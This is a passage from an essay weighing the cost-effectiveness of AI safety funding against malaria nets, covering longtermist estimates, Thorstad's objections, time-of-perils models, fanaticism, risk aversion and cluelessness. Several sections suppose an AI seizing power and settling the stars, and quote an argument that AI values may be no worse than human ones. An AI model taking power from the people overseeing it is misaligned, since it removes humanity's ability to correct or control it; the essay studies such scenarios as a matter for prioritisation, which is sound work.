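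A larger omission is harm other than death. Lashkari asks about catastrophes in which people survive but lose their work or come under the rule of whoever controls AI. The value of a statistical life does not count these harms, although permanent loss of control and extreme concentration of power are two of the main reasons people give for working on AI. If such outcomes make up half the danger, a calculation based on deaths leaves out half of what the work is meant to prevent.

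People alive today also have something to gain from AI. In an earlier thought experiment that Jones describes in the slides, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-off chance of killing everyone. If people dislike risk fairly strongly, they accept a chance of 2% at most, because more money adds little to lives that are already comfortable. But if AI would also halve death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, the same people would accept a chance of about 25%, because for someone who counts only the present generation, dying of cancer is as bad as dying because of AI.

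Shulman and Thornley's budget and Jones's model both assume that a country can pay for safety while AI develops at its usual pace. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. A law that delayed powerful AI by five years might cost the treasury almost nothing, but some people would die in those years of diseases that AI could have cured. If only people alive today count, the case for safety research that doesn't slow AI down is therefore fairly good, but the case for delay is much less certain. The trade-off changes if we also count the people who would never be born after an extinction.

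## What changes when future generations are counted

*The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Greaves and MacAskill, estimates that $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving a trillion lives. This estimate counts everyone who might live if humanity avoids a catastrophe. They calculate that the same $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives.

### A trillion lives for $100

The assumptions about AI itself are modest. Greaves and MacAskill note that experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1–10%, but they use only 0.1% for the coming century. They then assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The $1 billion therefore lowers the risk by one in 100,000:

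0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

Since $1 billion is ten million times $100, each $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion.

The enormous result comes from the number of future lives. To estimate it, they multiply the number of centuries civilisation might last by the number of people who could live in each. These are four of their six scenarios:

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
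|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only, for about as long as a mammal species lasts | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The largest scenarios account for most of the expected number of future lives, even for someone who thinks they are very unlikely. A one in 10,000 chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill consider 10²⁴ the least that anyone could reasonably expect. They also use two lower figures, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴, so that the argument doesn't rest only on speculative scenarios. A one in a billion chance of settling the Solar System is enough to give 10¹⁸, while the estimate of 10¹⁴ leaves out both space settlement and digital minds.

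The table shows how many lives' worth of good $100 does on each figure, with their estimates for pandemics and asteroids beside the one for AI:

| Expected future lives | AI safety | Preventing pandemics | Detecting asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 |
| 10¹⁴ | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

On the lowest population estimate, AI safety is the only one of the three that is more cost-effective than malaria nets, but it has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids and know what it cost to track them, whereas Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" for estimating the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. The 1% is their own judgement, though it leaves a lot of room for error. With 10¹⁴ future lives, AI safety would still match the nets if $1 billion prevented only one catastrophe in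 400,000.

If only present people count, the same $1 billion spent on AI safety would save an expected 80,000 of the eight billion people alive today, at $12,500 each. That is about three times the $4,000 per life that the paper uses for nets. On these assumptions, AI safety is therefore worse than nets, but it becomes 4,000 times better than nets once we add the lowest estimate of the number of future people.

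The comparison isn't quite even, though, because it counts the effects of AI safety over a million years or more, but only the lives that nets save soon. A child who survives malaria may have descendants and add to a country's growth. Greaves and MacAskill leave such effects out, and think it possible but unlikely that nets are the best way to help the far future.

### Three objections to the arithmetic

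The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully and that additional happy lives make the world better. Thorstad objects that estimates like these greatly overstate how many lives a project can save.

The first mistake is to treat a cut in this century's risk as a cut in all later risk. Nick Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives in all, and concludes that lowering existential risk by one in 100 million would be worth 100 million lives. His calculation works if the cut applies to the total risk over the whole billion years. But humanity would have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long only if the risk in every century stayed below about two in a million. People alive today may be able to lower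 the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but they have little control over the risk in the roughly ten million centuries after that.

The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that lowers the risk of extinction from a biological catastrophe by 1%. Under one of their three models of that risk, each year of life gained costs $18 to $50, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise go on living on Earth for a million years. Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century, which raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000 because people who escape the pandemic may soon die of something else. If the programme lowers the biological risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life.

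Greaves and MacAskill's lowest figure, 10¹⁴ future lives, is open to the same two objections. With ten billion lives per century, we would expect that many if the risk after this century were only 0.01% per century. Toby Ord puts the risk for this century at one in six.

The third mistake is to use the number of people the universe could hold instead of the number likely to live in it. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in many countries the average is too low to keep the population steady. In South Korea it was 1.1 in 2022. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the global average settles at 1.66. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

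This third objection is the weakest, because the projection would have to be almost certain to keep the expected number of lives that low. If there is a 1% chance that ten billion people per century live on Earth for a million years, that chance alone adds a trillion expected lives, about forty times the projection. Fertility also doesn't limit digital minds. Thorstad mostly sets these aside, but accepts that digital populations designed to expand would be far more likely than humans to fill the space available. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) rejects Thorstad's conclusions and gives 10⁵² as an example of how many people the future might hold. Even a tiny chance of such a number would outweigh any projection about births, but whether anyone should act on such a chance is a separate question.

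### Why removing this century's risk adds only one century

A simple model shows how much the later dangers matter. Ord proposed it, and Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) develops it. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value v, and that humanity has the same chance r of dying out in each one. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

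v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 4v. Now suppose someone removes all of this century's risk but can't affect any later century. Every term loses one factor of (1 − r):

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v ÷ r

At 20%, this is 5v. The gain is exactly one century's value, and it is the same for every level of risk:

v ÷ r − v(1 − r) ÷ r = v

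A higher risk gives us more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv, so halving a risk of 20% is worth the same as halving a risk of 2%. If we compare cuts in percentage points instead, the work is worth less when the risk is higher. A one-point cut is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

Thorstad considers several assumptions that would make reducing existential risk more valuable. Suppose the value of each century grows steadily, from v for this one to 10v for the tenth and 100v for the hundredth. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 50v if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 0.5v if it is 20%. If every century is instead worth v, a project that lowered the risk by a tenth in all of them would be worth only five ninths of v at 20% risk. In each case, a high and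 lasting risk keeps the value small because humanity probably won't survive to the later centuries.

But "small" means small compared with 10²⁴ lives. One century contains about ten billion lives, so removing even 1% of this century's total risk would be worth 100 million lives. If that cost $1 billion, it would save a life for every $10 spent. When the risk is high and constant, the model implies that reducing it isn't astronomically valuable, but it doesn't show that this work is worse than buying malaria nets.

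We can use the model to redo Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, keeping their assumption that $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion. If humanity survives this century, its expected future is v ÷ r, or 50 billion lives at a risk of 20%. Spending $100 on reducing the risk therefore saves an expected 0.05 lives, while spending it on nets saves 0.025.

| Who counts | Lives at stake | Lives saved per $100 of AI safety |
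|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 0.008 |
| The 20–30 billion people in the fertility projection | 20–30 billion | 0.02–0.03 |
| Ten billion per century, later risk 20% | 50 billion | 0.05 |
| Ten billion per century, later risk 1% | 1 trillion | 1 |
| Ten billion per century, later risk 0.1% | 10 trillion | 10 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's lowest figure | 100 trillion | 100 |

If the risk stays at 20%, counting every future generation makes AI safety only about six times as valuable as when we count just the people alive today. It is then twice as valuable as nets, a difference well within the uncertainty about what $1 billion achieves.

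*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, disputes how high the later risk is. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks a common figure of 0.1% per year is at least ten times too high. Over a century, 0.1% per year adds up to about 9.5%, and a tenth of that rate to about 1%. If the two rates are equally likely, humanity's expected lifespan is the average of the lifespans they imply, about 10 and 100 centuries, which is about 55 centuries. Averaging the rates instead would wrongly give 19 centuries. Uncertainty about a constant risk therefore makes the expected future longer than the average risk implies, because most of that expected future comes from the low-risk possibilities.

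### If the danger passes

Many people who are very worried about this century think later ones will be much safer. On this view, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is living through a "time of perils". It has become powerful enough to destroy itself, but if it survives long enough to control its new technologies, the danger will fall to a very low level and stay there.

To see what this changes, let the risk be r in this century and s in every later one. The value of the future becomes v(1 − r) ÷ s, and removing all of this century's risk raises it to v ÷ s. The gain is

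v ÷ s − v(1 − r) ÷ s = v × r ÷ s

When s equals r, we get v again, as before. When the risk falls, the gain grows in proportion:

| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Value of removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | v |
| 20% | 1% | 20v |
| 20% | 0.1% | 200v |
| 20% | 0.01% | 2,000v |

In this model, a high risk now makes work to reduce it more valuable, as most people would expect. So anyone who believes both that the present risk is very high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important must also believe that the risk will fall soon. Greaves and MacAskill could avoid this assumption by saying that the risk is low and will stay low, but then they couldn't also appeal to estimates like Ord's.

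The danger must also fall quickly. Suppose the risk is 20% per century until it drops to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 20v if the drop comes after one century, 2.8v if it comes after ten, and 0.1v if it comes after fifty. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and should do a great deal to survive it. The other will not be safe for a year, is almost certain to die before then whatever happens, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

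Thorstad considers three reasons why the risk might fall and finds none of them strong enough. The first is that people may become wiser and cooperate better. Thorstad calculates that even if the largest countries cared about the whole world as much as they now care about their own citizens, reducing the risk would become at most twenty times as important to them, far less than the argument needs. The second is that richer societies may spend more on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts. That model treats consumption as the source of the danger, though most of the feared catastrophes come from new technology, and it assumes that governments spend what is best for everyone. The third is that people may settle other planets. This would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 this century, and a colony on Mars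 would probably not be safe from an AI that could take over the Earth.

Thorstad points out that keeping the risk low is also a problem of cooperation between generations. If one generation runs a one-in-ten risk, 100,000 generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. Each would be tempted to take a chance for its own benefit, and no generation can punish those that come after it.

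### Whether aligned AI would end the danger

Thorstad leaves others to examine whether AI itself might solve this problem. A superintelligent AI that shared human goals could watch for engineered viruses, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival AI. Unlike a human generation, it might never have to hand the job to a successor. Surviving the arrival of AI would then remove most later risk, so AI risk would matter more than an equal risk from anything else.

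*Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023), a report for Rethink Priorities, divides this argument into 18 premises in four groups: the risk is high now, aligned AI would greatly reduce it, the future that follows would be long and good, and such a future has overwhelming moral importance. Bernard doesn't give each premise a probability but thinks it reasonable to give the whole argument less than 1%. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, the argument would have a 0.56% chance of being right if each premise had a 75% chance, and a 0.00038% chance if each had a 50% chance.

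This is the multiple-stage calculation that Vinding used against Gloor, and Bernard acknowledges that it has the same weakness. The premises are related, since an AI able to prevent every pandemic could probably also stop a hostile AI. Some premises are also unnecessary, such as the one that requires a significant risk from dangers other than AI. Bernard agreed with a reader that the argument works even if AI is the only danger.

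The second group matters most, and Bernard says that confidence in it is especially fragile. Aligned AI would have to be able to prevent every other catastrophe, including misaligned AI. It would have to stay aligned, never fall into the wrong hands, and deal with dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Bernard finds this last requirement the least plausible. Attack may also be so much easier than defence that even a superintelligence could prevent engineered plagues only by watching everyone, which people might refuse to allow. AI could also speed up the invention of new weapons.

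Nobody has shown that an AI's goals could last for ages, so the requirement that AI stay aligned faces the same doubt that weakened Gloor's lever claim. But even temporary protection could make surviving this century much more valuable. Suppose aligned AI keeps the risk at 0.1% per century for 10,000 years, and then the risk returns to 20%. Surviving this century is then worth about 100v, compared with 1,000v if the protection lasts and 5v if there is none. Under Greaves and MacAskill's other assumptions, $100 spent on AI safety would save about one life, forty times as many as $100 spent on nets.

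A small chance of safety makes a difference too. If there is a 1% chance that the later risk falls permanently to 0.1%, and otherwise it stays at 20%, the expected value of surviving is about 15v:

0.01 × 1,000v + 0.99 × 5v ≈ 15v

That is three times the value without any such chance, and would make AI safety about six times as good as malaria nets. A 10% chance would make it about forty times as good. So Bernard's doubts seriously weaken the claim that AI safety does trillions of times more good than anything else, but they weaken the claim that it does more good than nets much less. The second claim still depends on the guess that $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes.

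Another reason to lower these figures is that a world that nearly destroys itself is probably less well governed than one that was never in danger, so its later risk is likely to be higher and its future worse. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, takes this point from the economist Philip Trammell. If safety work makes a difference mainly in badly run worlds, we should value it by the future of those worlds rather than by the average future.

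### How good a surviving future would be

All these models give each century of survival the same fixed, positive value. *Better Futures*, a series of essays that MacAskill wrote partly with Fin Moorhouse, is about how much that value could vary. Even a future that seems wonderful to us might achieve only a small part of what is possible, for example because people failed to notice a great moral wrong, as many earlier societies did.

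To compare survival with quality, MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century and that, if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best one it could realistically achieve. Removing all the risk would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best possible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%:

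0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

On these numbers, there is 36 times as much to gain from improving the future as from eliminating the risk of catastrophe. Raising the future's quality from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating that risk.

The ratio depends on the risk. In a discussion of the series, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill says quality has more room for improvement as long as the risk is below 90%. At a risk of 50%, the ratio falls from 36 to nine.

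But how much good the next dollar does depends on more than the room for improvement. Nobody knows how to make a future civilisation 25% better, which MacAskill considers the strongest argument against prioritising quality. The essays conclude only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar importance. Much of the work MacAskill proposes still concerns AI, such as preventing a small group from using it to seize power, giving it good values as well as making it obedient, and deciding what rights digital minds should have. Counting the quality of the future therefore affects the choice between kinds of AI work more than it affects the importance of AI.

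### Whether humans should stay in control

The AI catastrophes in Greaves and MacAskill's paper need not leave the universe empty. An AI that seized power might settle the stars and create enormous numbers of other minds, and so might a dictator who handed power to an AI. The value of preventing a takeover is therefore the value of the future under human control minus the value of the future that the AI would create. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* contrasts such a takeover with an asteroid strike, which would kill everyone alive and prevent any later civilisation from using the stars.

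If the AI's civilisation would be 90% as good as ours, preventing a takeover gains only a tenth of the future's value. If it would be just as good, the value of future generations is the same either way, and only the harm to people alive today counts. In the calculation above, $100 spent on AI safety would then save 0.008 lives, less than a third as many as the same amount spent on nets. Greaves and MacAskill avoid this result by considering only catastrophes at least as bad as extinction, but an estimate of the chance of AI takeover may include milder ones.

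In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Matthew Barnett argues that we have no good reason to expect human values to be better than AI values. He calls the preference for human values "largely arbitrary" from an impartial point of view, and would be happy to give AIs some control of the future, as people do with their children. This is a good objection to favouring humans just because they are human, but it doesn't show that a future shaped by AI values would be as good as one shaped by human values. Humans know from their own lives that happiness and suffering matter, whereas an AI might feel nothing and fill the galaxy with machines that feel nothing either. But people still keep billions of animals in factory farms, despite knowing what suffering is like.

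### When suffering matters most

For altruists who want above all to reduce suffering, human control may be hardly better than the alternative. Vinding (2024), in *Thoughts on AI pause*, cites Brian Tomasik, a writer on future suffering, who gives only a 52% chance that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. Suppose that whichever outcome is better, the difference is equally large. The expected benefit of human control is then 4% of what it would be if we were sure that humans would do better:

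0.52 × 1 − 0.48 × 1 = 0.04

If the difference is 10% larger in the cases where humans do worse, the result becomes slightly negative:

0.52 × 1 − 0.48 × 1.1 = −0.008

Vinding thinks preventing horrific futures under human control is about as urgent as preventing them under AI control, and doubts that pausing AI development is among the best ways to do either.

The sign of the estimate can also change without any disagreement about the facts. Suppose that a human-led future would contain ten units of happiness and two of suffering, and that a particular AI-led future would contain no happiness and three units of suffering. If humanity died out and nothing replaced it, there would be neither. The table shows the value of each future when a unit of suffering counts for more than a unit of happiness:

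| Weight of suffering | Human-led future | Empty future | AI-led future with suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | −12 |
| 10 | −10 | 0 | −30 |

MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering deserves between four and ten times as much weight as happiness. In this example, preventing extinction is good with a weight of four but bad with a weight of ten, because survival then leads to more weighted suffering than happiness. With a weight of ten, multiplying by 10²⁴ lives makes the loss larger, so the estimate of a trillion lives saved per $100 becomes an estimate of enormous harm.

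In the last row, keeping humans in control still does good if the alternative is the AI-led future, since −10 is better than −30. A suffering-focused donor therefore needs to know which kind of future a project would prevent. This is one reason Vinding favours AI safety work aimed specifically at the worst outcomes.

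## Whether tiny effects and guessed probabilities can set priorities

The journalist Dylan Matthews described a conference of effective altruists at Google in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). When he questioned the focus on AI, people often told him that even a very small chance of lowering AI risk was worth more than fighting poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. That number is Bostrom's estimate for a future in which humanity travels between the stars and runs human minds on computers. With 10⁵² lives at stake, a one in 10⁵⁰ chance of securing that future is worth a hundred lives in expectation.

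Matthews objected that people make such probabilities up. Scott Alexander's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes his example of a $1,000 gift to an AI safety charity. If the gift lowers the chance of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, it saves 10³⁵ lives in expectation, but if the reduction is about 10⁻⁶⁵, it saves only a tenth of a trillionth of a life. Matthews doubted that anyone could tell which figure was right.

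Alexander replied that 10⁻⁶⁵ is not a believable guess about anything. He got roughly that number by multiplying the chances of several unlikely events. In a particular second, a tornado picks up an AI researcher, a meteorite hits him in mid-air and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. The day's newspaper reports a tied election between Trump and Sanders, and the researcher wins the same lottery for the second week running. A donation to a competent charity is surely more likely to help than all that is to happen. But his argument only rules out absurdly small numbers, and believable guesses can still differ enough to change the ranking of causes.

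### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the general problem in *Pascal's Mugging*. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's argument that living as a Christian is worthwhile for even a small chance of eternal bliss. In Yudkowsky's example, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue from 2009, the mugger instead promises a huge reward, and Pascal hands over his wallet. However little we believe the mugger, he can always name a reward so large that paying has the higher expected value.

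Philosophers call the underlying rule fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the claim that, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, however tiny, some finite prize is so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the sure benefit. The paper's main example is a choice between two ways to spend $2,000. One is certain to prevent a death from malaria. The other pays for research into computing with an exotic form of matter, which has a tiny chance of one day allowing infinitely many happy lives. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

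Wilkinson finds this verdict counterintuitive but thinks the alternatives are worse. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show why it is hard to avoid. Someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning it by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting any extra life is less than one in 10²¹.

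To avoid this result, we have to refuse one of the bargains or accept that a series of trades, each an improvement, can leave us no better off. We could justify refusing by saying that each extra happy life adds less value than the one before. But then the value of saving people today depends on how many happy lives there have already been, including those in ancient Egypt, and that number seems irrelevant to a decision about charity.

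Nobody has a solution that most philosophers accept. Alexander himself gives less than a third of his donations to existential risk and admits that he can't justify the limit. The case for AI safety is therefore much stronger if it doesn't depend on fanaticism.

### The risk and one donor's share of it

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. People who work on AI safety put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%, 20% or more. The author's own guess is about 1%, roughly the chance that a person has red hair, and people reason about chances like that all the time. In the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor similarly rejects the charge that his argument is "unfairly Pascalian". His reason is that smarter-than-human AI and space settlement both fit the known laws of physics.

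These replies concern the chance that the danger is real. A donor also needs to know the chance that a particular gift will prevent the catastrophe, and that is far smaller. The table uses assumptions from earlier calculations:

| Contribution | Chance that it prevents a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| $5,000, if each $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion | 1 in 20 billion |
| $5,000, if a 0.01-point reduction costs $12 million | 1 in 24 million |
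| Hazem's career, if the risk is 0.75% | about 1 in 55 million |
| Hazem's career, if the risk is 25% | about 1 in 1.6 million |
| A $10 billion budget that lowers the risk by 0.04 points | 1 in 2,500 |

Gloor's reply doesn't help with these numbers. A catastrophe can be quite likely while any one person has almost no influence over it.

A commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that the chance of the future containing an astronomical number of people is also small. The strongest longtermist claims depend on that chance, and a high risk of extinction lowers it. Gloor's point about physics gives some reason to think such a future is possible, but not that it is likely.

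If only the eight billion people alive today count, fanaticism can't determine the result, because a gift needs a better than one in eight billion chance of saving everyone to be worth more than one certain life. The first gift in the table saves 0.4 lives in expectation and the second about 333, so saving one life for certain with malaria nets is better than the first gift and much worse than the second. Neither comparison requires a number as tiny as 10⁻⁶⁵.

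### Why people vote

A tiny chance of making a difference can be worth pursuing, as in voting. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used polls and forecasts to estimate that an average American had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. In the four states where a vote mattered most, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

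*Casting the Decisive Vote* (Ord 2023) explains why such chances aren't negligible. Unless the result is nearly certain in advance, the chance that one vote decides an election can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. In a larger electorate, each vote is less likely to decide the result, but more people benefit if the better candidate wins. These two effects roughly cancel, so voting is worthwhile when the better candidate would benefit the average citizen enough to outweigh the effort of voting.

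Suppose the better candidate is worth $100 to each of 300 million citizens. A 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election is then worth $500. Even that assumes the voter knows which candidate is better. Someone who is only 55% sure, and would do equal harm by being wrong, should expect to do just $50 of good:

0.55 × $500 − 0.45 × $500 = $50

In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis suggests that chances of at least one in a million should never raise Pascalian worries. One of his examples from safety engineering is engine failure, which causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still train for it regularly, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging.

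Most of the table falls below that line, but what falls below it depends on how we group actions. By Lewis's rough estimate, failing to look before crossing a road carries about an 8 in a million risk of injury. Someone who ignored risks below one in 100,000 would therefore never look, and crossing once a day for 70 years would give them almost a one in five chance of being injured. Similarly, 200,000 gifts of $5,000 add up to $1 billion, which on the first row's assumptions would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. It would be odd to approve of spending the $1 billion but call every gift irrational. Petra Kosonen, in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, also argues that someone who ignores tiny probabilities can still be a longtermist.

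In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) finds that views on which the main longtermist projects aren't worthwhile tend to imply that voting and wearing a seatbelt aren't either. But Kokotajlo also thinks it naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion. Fastening a seatbelt takes almost no effort, so doing it doesn't commit anyone to spending a career on a project that is unlikely to succeed.

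The comparison with voting is weakest in the evidence behind the probabilities. Gelman and colleagues could base their estimate on polls and past elections, while the table's 1 in 24 million figure for AI safety comes from a guess that each doubling of the field's resources removes 5% of the risk. A commenter on Lewis's post suggests that a tiny probability is Pascalian only when it is more or less made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. By that test, giving to AI safety is more Pascalian than voting, even when its estimated chance of success is higher.

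### Attitudes to risk

Someone can accept all these probabilities and still refuse to maximise expected value. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* starts with a choice between a 99% chance of saving ten people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The long shot has the higher expected value, 12 lives against 9.9, but many people would choose the other. The report, by Laura Duffy, models three kinds of caution:

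- Some people dislike spending money that achieves nothing or does harm.
- Some care most about avoiding the worst outcomes for the world.
- Some distrust bets whose probabilities are themselves uncertain.

These attitudes can favour opposite choices. The scores below count powers of ten, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000 and −3 means at least 1,000 units of harm. Each column uses different units, so scores can be compared only within a column. The projects concern existential risk in general. The "risky" ones would do more good on average but are less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire.

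| Project | Expected value | Moderately averse to making no difference | Moderately averse to the worst outcomes | Moderately averse to the worst outcomes, and averse to uncertain probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, effects last 10,000–100,000 years | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Cautious, effects last 10,000–100,000 years | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky, effects last 100–1,000 years | 3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
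| Cautious, effects last 100–1,000 years | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A person who maximises expected value will give up a certainty of saving ten people for a better than 1% chance of saving 1,000. Duffy finds that someone who insists on at least a 3% chance, which is a moderate aversion to making no difference, should not fund any of the four risk projects. Even slight aversion rules out the two risky ones.

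For example, one simple rule raises the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome to the power 1.31, which turns 3% into about 1%. Suppose a gift has a 7 in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 3 in 10 million chance of causing an equally bad one. The rule shrinks the chance of success to about 9 in a billion. But it also lowers the chance of avoiding harm from 0.9999997 to about 0.9999996, which raises the chance of harm to about 4 in 10 million. The possible harm then weighs about 45 times as much as the possible good, even though the good is more than twice as likely.

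The best reply is that this attitude puts a donor's own record ahead of the people the donor wants to help. Suppose 500,000 donors face the same choice, and their gifts together would have a 35% chance of preventing the catastrophe and a 15% chance of causing one. The rule now gives success a weight of 0.25 and harm a weight of 0.19, so the donors would accept if they decided as a group, even though each would refuse if deciding alone.

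Aversion to the worst outcomes is easier to defend, and under it the risk projects do at least as well as nets in Duffy's results. But her model counts the loss of the future as the worst outcome and doesn't include futures full of suffering. Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening* that a decision rule which gives extra weight to bad outcomes can recommend against preventing extinction, because a long future might be miserable. Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2022) examines a related argument that we should be cautious on behalf of future people whose attitudes to risk we don't know.

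Risk aversion also affects the case that doesn't depend on the distant future. When Rethink Priorities counted only the next 120 to 180 years, slight aversion to making no difference made some projects worse than doing nothing. These projects had a 45% chance of raising the risk if they had any effect. Projects with a 10% chance stayed worthwhile under small to moderate aversion. So a cautious donor has a good reason to avoid projects that could easily backfire, but not to avoid AI safety altogether.

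### Estimates that shrink when evidence is thin

An estimate based on little evidence should move towards what we would have expected without it, which statisticians call the prior. Suppose that out of 1,000 untested projects, ten would each save 1,000 lives and the rest would save nobody. Before any evaluation, we should expect a project to save ten lives. Evaluators then give a rating of "1,000 lives" to nine of the ten good projects, but also to some of the useless ones. The expected value of a project with that rating depends on how often they make this mistake:

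| Share of useless projects rated "1,000 lives" | Lives we should expect a project with that rating to save |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 900 |
| 10% | 83 |
| 80% | 11 |

We can take a project's rating nearly at face value when the evidence behind it is good, but we learn almost nothing from the rating when the evidence is very poor. The risk of overrating a project is greatest for the one that looks best, because it is often the one whose rating is most inflated by errors. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* calls this the optimizer's curse. The $15-a-head social event that outranked every other programme in the Center for AI Safety's estimates is a likely example.

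Holden Karnofsky made the best-known argument for adjusting charity estimates in this way. He thinks the adjustment rules out existential-risk charities that rely on the size of the stakes without giving a strong reason to think they can make an impact, but he accepts that it doesn't rule out all charities working on existential risk.

Shrinking an estimate can't always offset astronomical stakes. If the ten good projects each saved a trillion lives, a project with the least reliable rating would still be expected to save 11 billion. Preventing this requires a prior in which projects that could do ten times as much good are more than ten times as rare. Such a prior may be reasonable for charities in general. But if it practically ruled out affecting humanity's survival, we would also have to ignore astronomers who had found an asteroid on course for Earth.

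The case based on people alive today is also open to this doubt, since nobody has measured how much of the risk a donation removes. But its claims are smaller, and it would still hold if its estimates were cut substantially. If the estimate of 333 lives for $5,000 fell by the same factor as the estimate in the table's last row, it would still be about four lives, compared with one from nets. Longtermist estimates need a larger correction because they also depend on forecasts of the distant future. In its overview of this work, Rethink Priorities reports that uncertainty grows as forecasts reach further ahead, so someone who updates on evidence in this way may give longer-range forecasts less and less weight.

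### Cluelessness

Even after shrinking an estimate, we may not know whether it should be positive at all. This problem is called cluelessness. Every action has consequences that last for centuries, and we can foresee hardly any of them. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives the example of someone whose main effect on history is to make a stranger late home from work. The delay changes which child the stranger conceives, and that child grows up to be a genius. The child could just as easily have become a tyrant. Since we have no reason to expect one more than the other, we can treat such accidents as cancelling out.

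The harder cases have real reasons on both sides. Restrictions on AI in one country might prevent a disaster, or let a more dangerous government take the lead. Malaria nets save children, but any economic growth that follows might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology.

The enormous numbers make this worse. Suppose $100 of AI safety work affects a trillion lives, as in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, but we aren't sure in which direction. If the chance that it helps is 50.0001%, and it otherwise does equal harm, the work saves two million lives in expectation. If the chance is 49.9999%, two million lives are lost in expectation. Nobody can estimate the chance that a research grant helps that precisely. Someone who can only place it between 49% and 51% gets an expected result anywhere from 20 billion lives lost to 20 billion saved.

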